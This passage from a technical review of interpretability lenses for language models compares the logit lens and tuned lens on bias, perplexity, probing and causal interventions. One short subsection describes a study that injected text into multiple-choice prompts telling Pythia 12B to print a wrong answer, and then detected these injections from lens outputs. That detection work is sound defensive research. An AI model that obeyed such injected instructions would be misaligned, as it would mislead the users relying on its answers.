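$$D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_l).$$

The logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B has a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens's average probability for a token is too low by a factor of 16, taking the geometric mean over tokens weighted by how often the model predicts them. At 5 bits, the factor is 32. For comparison, the final output of Pythia 160M has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia 12B, a factor of about 1.005, although the larger model has 75 times as many parameters. The smaller model therefore matches the larger one's overall token frequencies far more closely than the logit lens matches those of the model whose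 hidden states it reads.

The bias is also a lower bound on the average KL divergence at individual positions, because averaging can cancel differences between two sets of distributions but cannot create them. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average KL divergence between the logit lens's predictions and the final output is therefore at least about 4 bits.

A lens can have low bias and still be useless. For example, a lens that ignored its input and always returned the model's average word frequencies would have no bias. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens has far less bias than the logit lens. Its training should produce this result, because the loss penalizes giving any word too much or too little probability on average. Low bias is therefore a check that the correction worked, but it is not much evidence of what the hidden states contain.

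### Perplexity

Belrose and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicts the actual next token. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It did better on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models too. They plot perplexity against depth and describe the gain as substantial, but give no single figure for it.

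On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, both with and without the model's last layer. Running the last layer therefore doesn't replace the tuned lens's learned correction, and the two can be used together.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, not to minimize perplexity directly. But the model's output predicts the text well, so a lens that matches it more closely will usually have lower perplexity too. The perplexity comparison would be more independent of the training objective if the model's predictions often differed from the text.

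### Transfer to a fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning changed the frames inside a model, each fine-tuned version would need a new lens. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. They combined translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's unembedding and compared the resulting lens with one trained directly on Vicuna.

On RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, the lens borrowed from LLaMA was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna. If a token is about four bytes long, that is roughly 1.2 bits per token, which is noticeable but well below the bias of the logit lens on GPT-Neo. On a set of conversations from Anthropic, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The borrowed lens did substantially better than Vicuna's logit lens.

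Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has little effect on the representations that the tuned lens uses. The conversation result is somewhat weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both lenses were trained on RedPajama rather than conversations, and a lens trained on chat text might have shown a gap. Fine-tuning could also change parts of the hidden state that don't affect the lens's reading, which this test would not detect.

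### The problem with scoring a lens on the output

Bias, perplexity and KL divergence all give better scores to a lens that agrees with the final output, which is also what the tuned lens is trained to do. Testing on unseen text rules out simple memorization, but it doesn't show whether the final output is the right target for the question being asked.

Suppose a model has computed "France" at layer 12, and its final output gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "France" 0.1. A lens that produces these same probabilities from layer 12 has a KL divergence of 0 from the final output, which is a perfect score. Another lens gives "France" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and its KL divergence is 2.5 bits. The second lens is a much better guide to what the model has computed at layer 12, but every measure based on the final output ranks it lower.

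The 2023 results show that the tuned lens recovers a model's final prediction better than the logit lens does, across many models and a lot of text. This makes it better for finding how early a prediction becomes recoverable, but the results don't show whether the model has made the prediction by then. Belrose and colleagues addressed part of this question with causal tests, which erase directions from the hidden state and compare the effects on the lens and the model. Another approach is to score a lens against something other than the model's output.

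### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text meant to override a model's instructions. Belrose and colleagues added one to multiple-choice questions for Pythia 12B, telling the model to print a wrong answer, and recorded the tuned lens's probabilities for the possible answers at every layer. Anomaly detectors trained on these probabilities for normal prompts alone distinguished injected prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. Detectors using the logit lens did worse on most tasks. However, a simpler detector that used the hidden states of one middle layer matched or beat the tuned lens on all but one task.

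### How much information the readings retain

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured what survives that reduction in three models that accept images: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model a picture and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover facts about the picture from different parts of the computation. Most of these facts were irrelevant to the answer.

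One kind of probe received the hidden state, which contains thousands of numbers, from whichever layer worked best. A second received a tuned-lens trajectory, which is the logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer. This is only 66 to 82 numbers, because there are between 33 and 41 layers. For a fair comparison, a third received the same number of logits from the final output, using the highest-scoring tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B with linear probes. The scores are accuracies adjusted for unequal class sizes, except in the fourth column of results, which gives the average error in counting the other objects.

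| Information given to the probe | Colour of the object | Shape | Size | Counting error | Person in photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Final logits for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory for "Yes" and "No" | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| The same number of final logits | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
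| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The trajectory retains far more information than the two final logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues included other spellings of "yes" and "no", such as "NO", accuracy for colour rose to 0.84, almost as high as for the full hidden state. A tuned lens trained to predict the output evidently doesn't filter out everything irrelevant to the answer.

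But the final logits contain much of the same information as the trajectory. With equal numbers of logits, the final output did better than the trajectory on colour and slightly worse on counting. Since the colour of a sphere can still be recovered from the final output, recovering it from the trajectory is not good evidence that the lens has exposed a hidden step. The comparison depends on the probe, however. A small neural network that could use the order of the layers raised the trajectory's score for detecting a person from 0.75 to 0.90 and reduced the counting error to 0.94. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not try a similar network on the final logits, which have no such order.

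When the probes used a single layer, the best hidden state always came from an intermediate layer, but tuned-lens logits from intermediate layers were almost always much worse than the final logits. The information loss comes mainly from keeping only a few logits, as people do when they read a lens by its top tokens, rather than from the translator. If the translator's matrix is invertible, the complete set of logits over the vocabulary preserves nearly everything in the hidden state except what normalization removes.

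The probes also detect information that no one would notice by looking at the readings. A lens probability of 0.8 for "Yes" at layer 20 wouldn't look related to the colour blue, but a trained classifier can identify the colour from small variations in such probabilities across layers.

When Fedzechkina and colleagues read the trajectories in the ordinary way, the favoured answer often switched between "Yes" and "No" in early and middle layers. It switched more often when they blurred the picture or added noise, and when the object was less prominent. With heavy noise, the models tended to answer "No" even when the object was present, but the middle-layer readings often still gave "Yes" a fairly high probability. The researchers suggest that difficult pictures prolong the model's deliberation. Another possible explanation is that the lenses become less reliable on such pictures, because they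 were trained only on text and hidden states from a noisy image may be unlike anything in that training.

### Reading image tokens

A model that accepts images usually has a vision encoder, a separate network that divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. A connector then maps these vectors into the language model's token embedding space. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the hidden states at these image positions can be read as words that describe the picture.

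GPT-5 received an image with one patch outlined, along with the five words that a lens ranked highest for that patch. The patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one word was related to it or to the rest of the image. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. Unlike bias or perplexity, this interpretability score doesn't depend on what the model being studied eventually outputs.

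Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses for four combinations of language model and vision encoder. They chose the three on which the logit lens had scored lowest and the one on which it had scored highest. The table gives the percentage of interpretable patches, averaged over layers.

| Language model | Vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Tuned minus logit | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
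| LLaMA3-8B | SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | +1.8 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | −0.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | −3.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B | CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | −9.1 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens outscored the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pair and did worse on the other three. On OLMo-7B with CLIP, it helped in early layers but scored 31 to 44 points lower than the logit lens between layers 24 and 31.

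The last column is for LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues introduced. It runs about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and stores hidden states for their words at several layers. To read an image position, it finds the stored vectors closest in direction to the hidden state there and returns their words, without using the unembedding. Its high scores show that hidden states at image positions often resemble those of relevant words, even where the tuned lens returns nothing recognizable.

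The tuned lens may have done poorly because the final output is a bad target at image positions. Krojer and colleagues froze the language model and trained the connector only on how well the model predicted caption words, so nothing required the output at an image position to describe the patch. Even a sensible output there might be a guess at what comes next. When a picture contained written words, the logit lens often returned plausible continuations of the text, while LatentLens returned the words themselves. A tuned lens that matched the output perfectly would reproduce those continuations.

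The lenses may also have had too little training. Krojer and colleagues used about 1.15 million image tokens and a learning rate of 0.1, compared with about 66 million tokens and a rate of 1.0 in the 2023 recipe. They don't report how closely the trained lenses matched the final output, so it is hard to tell whether the lenses matched it poorly, or matched it well and were still uninformative about the image. The large drop in late layers is puzzling either way, since those layers are closest to the output and should need the least correction.

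LatentLens is also biased, because its stored words all come from descriptions of pictures and are more likely to suit a picture than words from a general vocabulary. This bias probably doesn't explain most of its lead, because when Krojer and colleagues applied it to a connector trained for only 100 steps, about 12% of patches were interpretable, compared with 71% after full training. They did not test whether the words it finds correspond to anything that affects the model's answers.

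## A traced completion and unit counts in one small transformer

Averages over millions of tokens show how closely a lens matches a model's output, but not which words it finds in a particular middle layer or which component wrote them. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, July 2026) traces one completion through every layer of a single small model, using the logit lens and a tuned lens, then counts how many of the model's units write something nameable.

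### A model made of detectors

The model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 entries. Oskin trained it from a single random seed on one pass through a collection of web text. Its overall layout is that of the smallest GPT-2, but its feed-forward units work differently. Each one starts from two numbers between 0 and 1,

$$A = \sigma(w_a \cdot x), \qquad B = \sigma(w_b \cdot x),$$

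where $x$ is the layer's input and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes any number into that range. Oskin calls $A$ and $B$ operands. The unit then computes $AB$, which is high only when both operands are high, and $A(1-B)$, which is high only when $A$ is high and $B$ is low. Penalties during training push the operands towards 0 or 1, so that each acts as a detector that is either on or off. The attention heads use the same construction for the information they move between positions.

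Each product scales a fixed vector, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. Oskin did not constrain the directions of these vectors, so even a detector with clear on and off states can write a vector that $W_U$ does not read. This is why the model needs a lens.

Oskin describes the model's quality as on par with an ordinary transformer's. It scores 0.232 on LAMBADA, slightly below the 0.248 to 0.274 that Oskin later measured across five ordinary models of the same size. Results from three more seeds in that later paper are a reason for caution about readability scores from one seed. Those three trained badly, but their units scored higher than the good models' units on a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal its inputs.

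### From "best of times" to "worst"

The model completes the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". At each layer, Oskin decodes the attention output and the feed-forward output and lists the five highest-ranked words for each. In the GPT-2 grid, nostalgebraist decoded the whole residual stream instead. The table gives the feed-forward lists for seven of the twelve layers.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
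|---|---|---|
| 3 | swoop, apt, imperson, ang, bal | confusion, highlight, main, frustration, worst |
| 4 | che, bach, ear, ort, rig | last, contract, order, plan, support |
| 5 | exact, ada, lethal, ad, fully | opposite, (line break), exact, last, after |
| 6 | hu, date, ey, happen, due | tear, veto, dates, lamb, decre |
| 9 | est, most, worst, best, least | worst, most, first, longest, hardest |
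| 10 | most, best, first, only, new | worst, best, year, only, most |
| 11 | darkest, circle, hearts, happiest, worst | darkest, circle, hearts, happiest, worst |

Under the logit lens, words related to the completion appear only at layers 9 to 11, and most of the earlier lists are fragments. Under the tuned lens, "worst" appears at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. The attention write at layer 5 also decodes to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". The two lenses agree at layer 11 because vectors there need almost no correction.

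Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute an abstract structure, consisting of a superlative and an antonym-finding operation, and that the last layers select the word. On this account, the tuned lens reveals the computation six layers earlier than the logit lens does. Oskin attributes "worst" and "opposite" to single units, although the grid has only one feed-forward list per layer.

### How early does "worst" appear?

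The gap of six layers depends on what counts as an appearance.

| Criterion for the feed-forward list | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| "worst" is in the top five | Layer 9 | Layer 3 |
| "worst" is in the top five and stays there | Layer 11 | Layer 9 |
| "worst" comes first | Never | Layer 9 |

"Worst" is fifth in its layer-3 list, then doesn't appear in any tuned-lens list, including those for attention, until layer 9. This does not rule out an early start, because the residual stream keeps what a layer writes and later layers don't have to write it again. But the only evidence for an early start is one word in fifth place, and the tuned half of the grid contains about 120 words. A reader who knows the answer will probably find a few suitable words among that many.

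Accidental matches are most likely with common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tuned-lens readings of early layers mostly favour the ten most frequent tokens, which a model can guess from very little information. "Worst" and "opposite" are not that common, so this tendency does not explain those matches.

A more serious alternative is that the early lists contain ordinary continuations of "it was the". The words "highlight", "main" and "worst" could easily follow that phrase in text that never mentions the best of anything, and so could "opposite", "exact" and "last" at layer 5. Putting an unrelated clause in front of "it was the" would test this. If "worst" and "opposite" stayed in the lists, they would have little to do with finding an antonym. Oskin does not report such a control.

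The prompt is also the often-quoted opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, so a model trained on web text may have memorized the next word. A less familiar contrast, such as "It was the tallest of the towers, it was the", would give better evidence of an antonym operation.

### Readings from different positions

All the logit-lens lists come from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. For the tuned lens, Oskin decoded each write at the position where it looked most relevant to the task. The prompt has ten tokens, so each tuned list is the best of up to ten candidates, and judging relevance required knowing the answer. Some of the tuned lens's apparent advantage could come from this choice of position.

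The choice affects some readings more than others. The lists with "worst" and "opposite" come from the final position, so position does not make their comparison with the adjacent logit-lens lists unfair. The list with "ever", "imaginable" and "possible" comes from the word "of" in the first clause. Attention excludes later tokens, so the model had processed only "It was the best of" at that point. It could not have been computing the opposite of "best", because nothing yet indicated that a second clause would follow.

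The three words go well with "best", as in "the best ever" or "the best possible". They may show that the model has encoded a superlative, which an attention head could later carry to the final position. That information would then contribute to the answer, but the trace does not follow it from "of" to the end. The trace also gives no logit-lens reading at "of", so it is unclear whether the tuned lens was needed to see these words.

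### The case for "opposite"

Barez and colleagues warn that a tuned lens mainly shows what a model is likely to predict, not what the model is computing. This objection could apply to the layer-3 reading, because "worst" is the model's output and the lens may have predicted it before the model computed it.

"Opposite" is different because it appears in neither the prompt nor the completion, so we wouldn't expect it from a lens that only skipped ahead. It also describes the relation between "best" and "worst". Unless it is a coincidence or an ordinary continuation, it is an intermediate concept that the tuned lens showed and the logit lens did not. This is the most interesting reading in the trace, but it is only one word on one prompt.

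### Applying a whole-state lens to a single write

Both tuned readings also depend on using the lens on something it was not fitted to read. Oskin fitted one map per layer to complete residual vectors, then applied it to individual writes. The algebra partly justifies this. If the residual vector is a sum of writes $w_1, w_2, \dots$, then

$$A_l h_l + b_l = A_l w_1 + A_l w_2 + \dots + b_l,$$

so $A_l w_i$ is exactly what write $i$ contributes to the corrected vector, before normalization. But a write can contribute to the lens's prediction without contributing to the model's.

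Oskin fitted the lens by ridge regression instead of minimizing KL divergence. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error in predicting the final vectors, plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose that two units always fire together and equally strongly but write in different directions, and that later layers turn only the second unit's write into "worst". The regression can't determine from the data which unit matters, so it splits the weight evenly between them, because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Decoding the first unit's write alone will then give "worst", although removing that unit would not change the answer.

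The layer-3 write could likewise have no effect on the completion. Testing this would require removing the write and checking whether the completion changes. The trace does not include this test, though the study edits units in a separate experiment.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, makes the related point that direct projection may be less accurate for components inside a layer than for the residual stream. One remedy is to fit the lens to the kind of vector it will read. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes Attention Lens, which trains separate lenses for the outputs of attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. This removes the mismatch between whole states and single writes, but it would not necessarily remove the bystander problem, since any lens fitted to predict something can rely on whatever accompanies the cause.

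### The same prompt in two related models

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) had already used the prompt on a closely related model, which gave "worst" a probability of 0.83. The study used direct logit attribution, which needs no fitted lens, to find what raised the logit of "worst". The main contributors included a unit at layer 11 that promotes superlatives such as "most" and "greatest", and a unit at layer 8 that promotes words such as "not" and "less". Out of 50,257 tokens, "worst" was the 9th most promoted by the layer 11 unit and the 39th most promoted by the layer 8 unit.

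In a conventional transformer of the same size, the attribution identified a superlative unit at layer 10 and a unit at layer 11 that promotes grim words such as "hell" and "dead". "Worst" is both superlative and grim, so a model could produce it by combining "extreme" with "bad", without computing the opposite of "best". The conventional model's attention writes were unreadable, with "worst" ranked below 44,000th.

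These results support the later half of Oskin's account, since the units that directly raise the logit of "worst" the most are near the end of all three models. They do not test the earlier half, because direct logit attribution ignores any effect a unit has through later layers. A layer-5 unit that caused later units to produce an opposite could score close to zero.

### Detecting and naming

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* also reports results from more than one prompt. Oskin gives a middle-layer decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 for the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned linear lens. The study does not specify what counts as a correct decoding, so the four- to sevenfold improvement is easier to interpret than the accuracies themselves.

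Most of the counts concern two properties of the feed-forward units. An operand is selective if it lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of tokens and its variance is at least 0.003. The variance requirement excludes operands that are stuck on or off, but even an operand that switches fully on for only one token in 300 would meet it. By this definition, 78% of the operands are selective.

That figure applies to this model, not to transformers in general, because Oskin trained the model with a penalty on operands whose variance falls below the same threshold. Many operands ended up just above it. Oskin warns that the count can change by tens of percentage points between training checkpoints, while the average share of values close to 0 or 1 stays near 90%.

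A unit is nameable if the tokens its write vector promotes most form a recognizable category. With the logit lens, 7,131 of 18,432 units (38.7%) are nameable. Oskin concludes that the model detects about twice as much as it names.

The two percentages may be shares of different things. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives a formula by which a layer of this size has 1,536 pairs of operands, or 18,432 over twelve layers. Each pair has two operands and two products with separate write vectors, so counting either operands or products would double that total. The total of 18,432 therefore suggests one verdict per pair, while the 78% is a share of operands.

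Selectivity also differs from nameability in that it concerns what activates a unit, while nameability concerns what the unit promotes. In a variant of the model, one unit activates on words such as "longer" and "more" and promotes "than". The unit has a clear function, but it fails the naming test because "than" alone is hardly a category of content. A reader who knew only that the unit promotes "than" couldn't tell that it detects comparatives.

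Oskin says that about 7,000 feed-forward units are nameable under a scheme of seven categories. That is close to the main count of 7,131, which probably uses the same scheme. The attention study also used seven categories: modality, time, place names, quantity, action verbs, cognition and people. A unit that promoted colour names would be easy to name but would fit none of these.

### What an either-frame count needs

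Some units may have seemed nameless only because the logit lens read them in the wrong frame. Oskin therefore decoded each unit again through its layer's tuned lens and counted it as nameable if it passed under either lens. The share of nameable units rose from 38.7% to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one middle layer.

Giving units a second chance to pass raises the pass rate even if the second lens is useless, because some will pass by chance. Of the 61.3% of units that failed under the logit lens, 43% passed under the tuned lens. Chance would account for about 12 of the 26.6 points gained if random directions passed the tuned test 20% of the time, and for the whole gain if they passed 43% of the time. Oskin doesn't report how often random directions pass for this count.

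The chance rate from the logit lens may not apply to the tuned lens, because ridge regression shrinks directions that do little to predict the final vector and keeps the ones that do. The resulting map pushes a random write towards common outputs, which are likely to form a category. In the extreme case, a map that sent every vector towards the superlatives would give every unit in the layer the same category name. A proper control would pass random vectors of the same length as the real writes through the same lens and apply the same seven categories.

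The combined figure also doesn't show how well the tuned lens does by itself. Its own rate could be anywhere from 26.6%, if it named only units that the logit lens had missed, to 65.3%, if it named every unit that passed. In the first case, it would do worse than the logit lens.

Oskin took more precautions in the September 2026 paper, which uses no fitted lens on the grounds that anyone who relies on one must first understand it. The paper also compares its readings with chance. A unit's weights identify its eight strongest inputs with 58.9% accuracy, which is 37 times the chance rate. A write vector read alone narrows down what a unit does only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, because a unit's contribution depends about as much on when it fires as on what it writes. If that also holds for the July model, naming its units from their write vectors would be unreliable with any lens.

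### Readable units in unreadable layers

Oskin says that under the logit lens a unit's write looks like noise in the middle of the network but is legible at either end. The caption to the layer-by-layer counts describes nearly the opposite pattern, with the share of units that the logit lens can name peaking in the middle and falling to about 10% at the final layer.

Both descriptions could be right if "noise" refers to everything a layer holds and the counts refer to separate units. Suppose three units in a middle layer add logits of (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) to three words. Each unit favours one word, but their sum, (2, 2, 2), favours none. The reverse can happen at the end of the network. Two units might add (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), each leaving a tie between two words, while their sum, (2, 1, 1), favours the first word.

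This matches Oskin's explanation that final-layer units make fine adjustments to many tokens at once. The study also concludes that a concept becomes readable as a word only in the last one or two layers. That may be true of the residual stream as a whole, but it is not true of the units, which are hardest to name in the final layer. The middle layers also vary, and their average of 38.7% includes the layer where only 15% of units could be named with the logit lens.

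### Why one map may not suit every unit

About 35% of units have no name under either lens. One of Oskin's explanations is that units in the same layer write in different frames, so a map that suits most of the residual stream can make some units harder to read.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a clockwise quarter-turn corrects the reading of (0, 2) from "best" to "worst". Suppose another unit in that layer writes in the unembedding's frame and adds (0, 2) to promote "best". The logit lens reads this unit correctly, but the quarter-turn changes its reading to "worst". An either-frame count would accept the unit without showing which reading was right.

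The example is somewhat artificial, because later layers cannot distinguish two identical vectors either. They could treat (0, 2) as "worst" in one case and "best" in another only if something else in the residual stream differed. Units with different frames will therefore usually write in different directions, and a 768 × 768 matrix is large enough to rotate some directions and leave others unchanged.

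So in many cases the regression may have missed a suitable map. Squared error gives most weight to the directions in which states vary most, and the ridge penalty shrinks the fit along directions with little variation. A unit that fires rarely or writes weakly therefore has little influence on the fit. Refitting the lens with more data and a smaller penalty would show how many units are unnamed for this reason. Oskin instead connects the different frames to the lack of a privileged basis, but the freedom to choose a basis applies to the whole model and does not explain why two units in one layer would differ.

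### Units that no word describes

Many of the unnamed 35% of units may be unselective, rather than detectors of something that can't be put into words. If the percentages refer to the same units, 22% are not selective. Oskin states that every nameable unit is selective. If that remains true when the tuned lens is included, only 12.7% of units are both selective and unnamed. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as 34.7%. The final layer accounts for about 7.5 percentage points of the unnamed total, and a change of frame is unlikely to make more of its units nameable because the lens there is already close to the identity.

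Still, some content probably has no vocabulary reading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. These vectors often do not decode to the words the task calls for. A tuned lens did not help, and it slightly reduced readability on at least four of the six models. That lens was diagonal, so it could rescale and shift each entry of a vector but not rotate the vector. Rescaling and shifting were not enough to recover the words, but the study leaves open whether a full matrix would have recovered them.

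In Oskin's model, some of the unnamed content does not belong to any single unit. Setting one $AB$ product to zero usually has almost no effect on the loss, but setting all of them to zero raises it by 0.65, which nearly doubles perplexity. Oskin then removed one layer's products at a time and restored only their main directions of variation. Recovering 95% of the effect took four directions at the first layer and about 256 at layers 9 and 10.

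The clearest of these shared patterns is active at boundaries between clauses and sentences, including at words such as "But", "If" and "When". It is spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduces it. A person can describe when it is active, but what it writes does not decode to any token, so a list of five vocabulary words would not reveal it. If the search for an antonym is spread out in the same way, "opposite" at layer 5 may be only the part of that search that corresponds to a word.

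## Interventions that test whether the model uses what the lens reads

In the small transformer, the tuned lens reads "opposite" in what layer 5 writes to the residual stream, but Oskin did not remove that write to see whether the model would still answer "worst". Without such a test, it is unclear whether later layers use what the lens reads. Later layers respond to only some directions in the residual stream, while a fitted lens can rely on any direction that helps it predict the output.

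In an intervention, a researcher changes an intermediate layer's vector, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the new output with the original. If erasing a direction changes the output, the model was using something along that direction. If the output stays the same, either the model did not use that direction or another part of the vector carried the same information.

### Readable information that the model does not use

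Experiments with other readouts show that how easily information can be read from a model's vectors doesn't reliably indicate whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could recover the count only weakly from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet replacing those vectors could flip the model's answer. In the final layers, the probe read the count clearly from the same positions, but replacing the vectors had little effect, probably because the model had already copied the necessary information to the position that produces the answer.

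The size of an intervention's effect on a readout is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes removing features from a model that was judging statements true or false. Removing the features most aligned with a probe shifted the probe's reading the most, but changed the model's answers much less than removing features that the model's output also depended on. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), three components shifted a Jacobian-lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the output differed by a factor of 7.4.

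A probe's direction may not affect the output. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a probe that could detect a certain type of error in a model's written reasoning. Pushing the model's layer-21 vectors along the probe's direction changed its error rates no more than pushing them along a random direction.

The tuned lens could have the same problem, because its training does not check which directions the later layers use.

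### Causal basis extraction

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. They used a method they call causal basis extraction to search for the directions that most influence the lens's output, then measured whether those directions also influence the model's output.

The search needs a way to erase a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over a dataset, the erased state is

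$$r(h, v) = h + \big((\bar h - h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Mean ablation sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to its average and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Setting the component to zero instead could be misleading. Suppose it always lies between 9.9 and 10.1, and later layers rely on it as a constant. It carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to 0 could change the output drastically, while setting it to its average, about 10, would have little effect.

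The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is the average KL divergence between the outputs of $f$ before and after the erasure:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big].$$

With the tuned lens as $f$, the search finds one direction at a time. The first direction, $v_1$, has the greatest influence on the lens. Each later direction is the most influential one perpendicular to all those already found. If the directions didn't have to be perpendicular, the search would keep returning slight variations on $v_1$.

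Belrose and colleagues ran the search on 131,072 tokens. Each new direction should have less influence than the last, but the optimizer sometimes missed the most influential one, so they sorted the directions by influence at the end.

They then ran the model on a sample of text up to the layer in question, erased one of the directions at every token position, and ran the remaining layers. They measured the direction's influence on the model as the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, averaged over positions.

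At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. Belrose and colleagues also found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This second result matters more, because such directions should exist if the lens relied on information the model ignores.

Erasing any of the directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits on average, even when it hardly changed the lens's output. One likely reason is that the lens reads a single position, while the model's later attention heads also use earlier positions, where the direction had also been erased.

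Part of the 0.89 correlation may arise because the hidden states vary more along some directions than others. Erasing a high-variance direction changes the vector more, which will affect almost any function of it. Comparing directions with equal variance would show how much of the correlation remains.

The search can also miss that a lens relies on information the model doesn't use, if that information always accompanies something the model does use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, with values (2, 2) when the model will answer "Paris" and (−2, −2) when it will answer "Rome". The later layers use only the first entry, as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The lens uses the average of the two entries instead. Its readings match the model's output perfectly, although half of its evidence comes from the second entry.

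| Direction erased | Influence on the lens (bits) | Influence on the model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First entry alone | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Second entry alone | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both together, along (1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Erasing the second entry alone would expose the problem. But causal basis extraction starts with (1, 1), the direction with the greatest influence on the lens. The only perpendicular direction left is (1, −1). These states never vary along it, so its influence on both the lens and the model is zero, and the test would show perfect agreement. Real entries are rarely this strongly correlated, so the test can catch some unused information, but it becomes less effective as the correlation increases.

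### Whether the lens and the model change in the same way

Two outputs can change by the same amount in different ways. For example, suppose the lens and the model start with the same probabilities, and erasing a direction lowers the probability of "Paris" by the same amount in both. The lost probability could go to "Rome" in the lens's output but to "the" in the model's.

| | Paris | Rome | the |
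|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lens, after | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Model, after | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The influence is 0.25 bits in each case, so the first test cannot detect the disagreement. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a second test, of what they call stimulus-response alignment. The stimulus is the change in the lens's output, and the response is the change in the model's. For each word $j$, with lens probabilities $q_j$ and model probabilities $p_j$, these are

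$$s_j = \log\frac{q_j^{\text{after}}}{q_j^{\text{before}}}, \qquad r_j = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{after}}}{p_j^{\text{before}}}.$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of changes, after subtracting each list's average. The calculation weights each token by its probability in the model's original output, so thousands of rare tokens don't dominate the result. A score of 1 means the two outputs changed in the same direction, regardless of the size of the change, and −1 means they changed in opposite directions.

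In the example, the score is 0.64, which is fairly high for a lens that predicted the wrong replacement. This is because both outputs agree about "Paris", which has half the weight. The score can therefore be positive even when the outputs disagree about which words gain.

Belrose and colleagues measured alignment at every layer of Pythia 160M. They took the ten directions that most influence the lens and replaced the hidden state's components along those directions with the corresponding components from another text, chosen at random. This keeps each component within the range the model normally produces. They changed one token position at a time and averaged the scores.

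Alignment was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher at every layer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Any reasonable lens should show the rise with depth, because fewer layers remain in which the model could do something different. The comparison between lenses is more informative, but each lens was tested with a different set of ten directions, so some of the tuned lens's advantage could come from having directions whose effects are easier to predict.

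Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, made similar comparisons on the largest GPT-2. They considered the original search "expensive and unstable", so they took their directions from a singular value decomposition of the lens's matrix, weighted by how the hidden states vary. They also built a lens that keeps the model's later feed-forward units but replaces each later attention layer's output at the final position with a learned constant. This lens scored better than the tuned lens at every layer, both on how well the sizes of the changes matched and on whether they went in the same direction.

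The competing lens has an advantage because it runs part of the model it imitates, but its lead still shows that an affine map misses some of how the model uses a hidden state. Li and Janson suggest that a lens may rely on features that correlate with information attention will bring in later. For example, the vector at the final position might encode that the prompt concerns a French landmark before an attention head has brought over the landmark's name. The lens could predict "Paris" from that feature. Erasing the feature would then change the lens's reading but might not change the model's answer, which depends on the name.

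### A direction can matter without meaning what the lens prints

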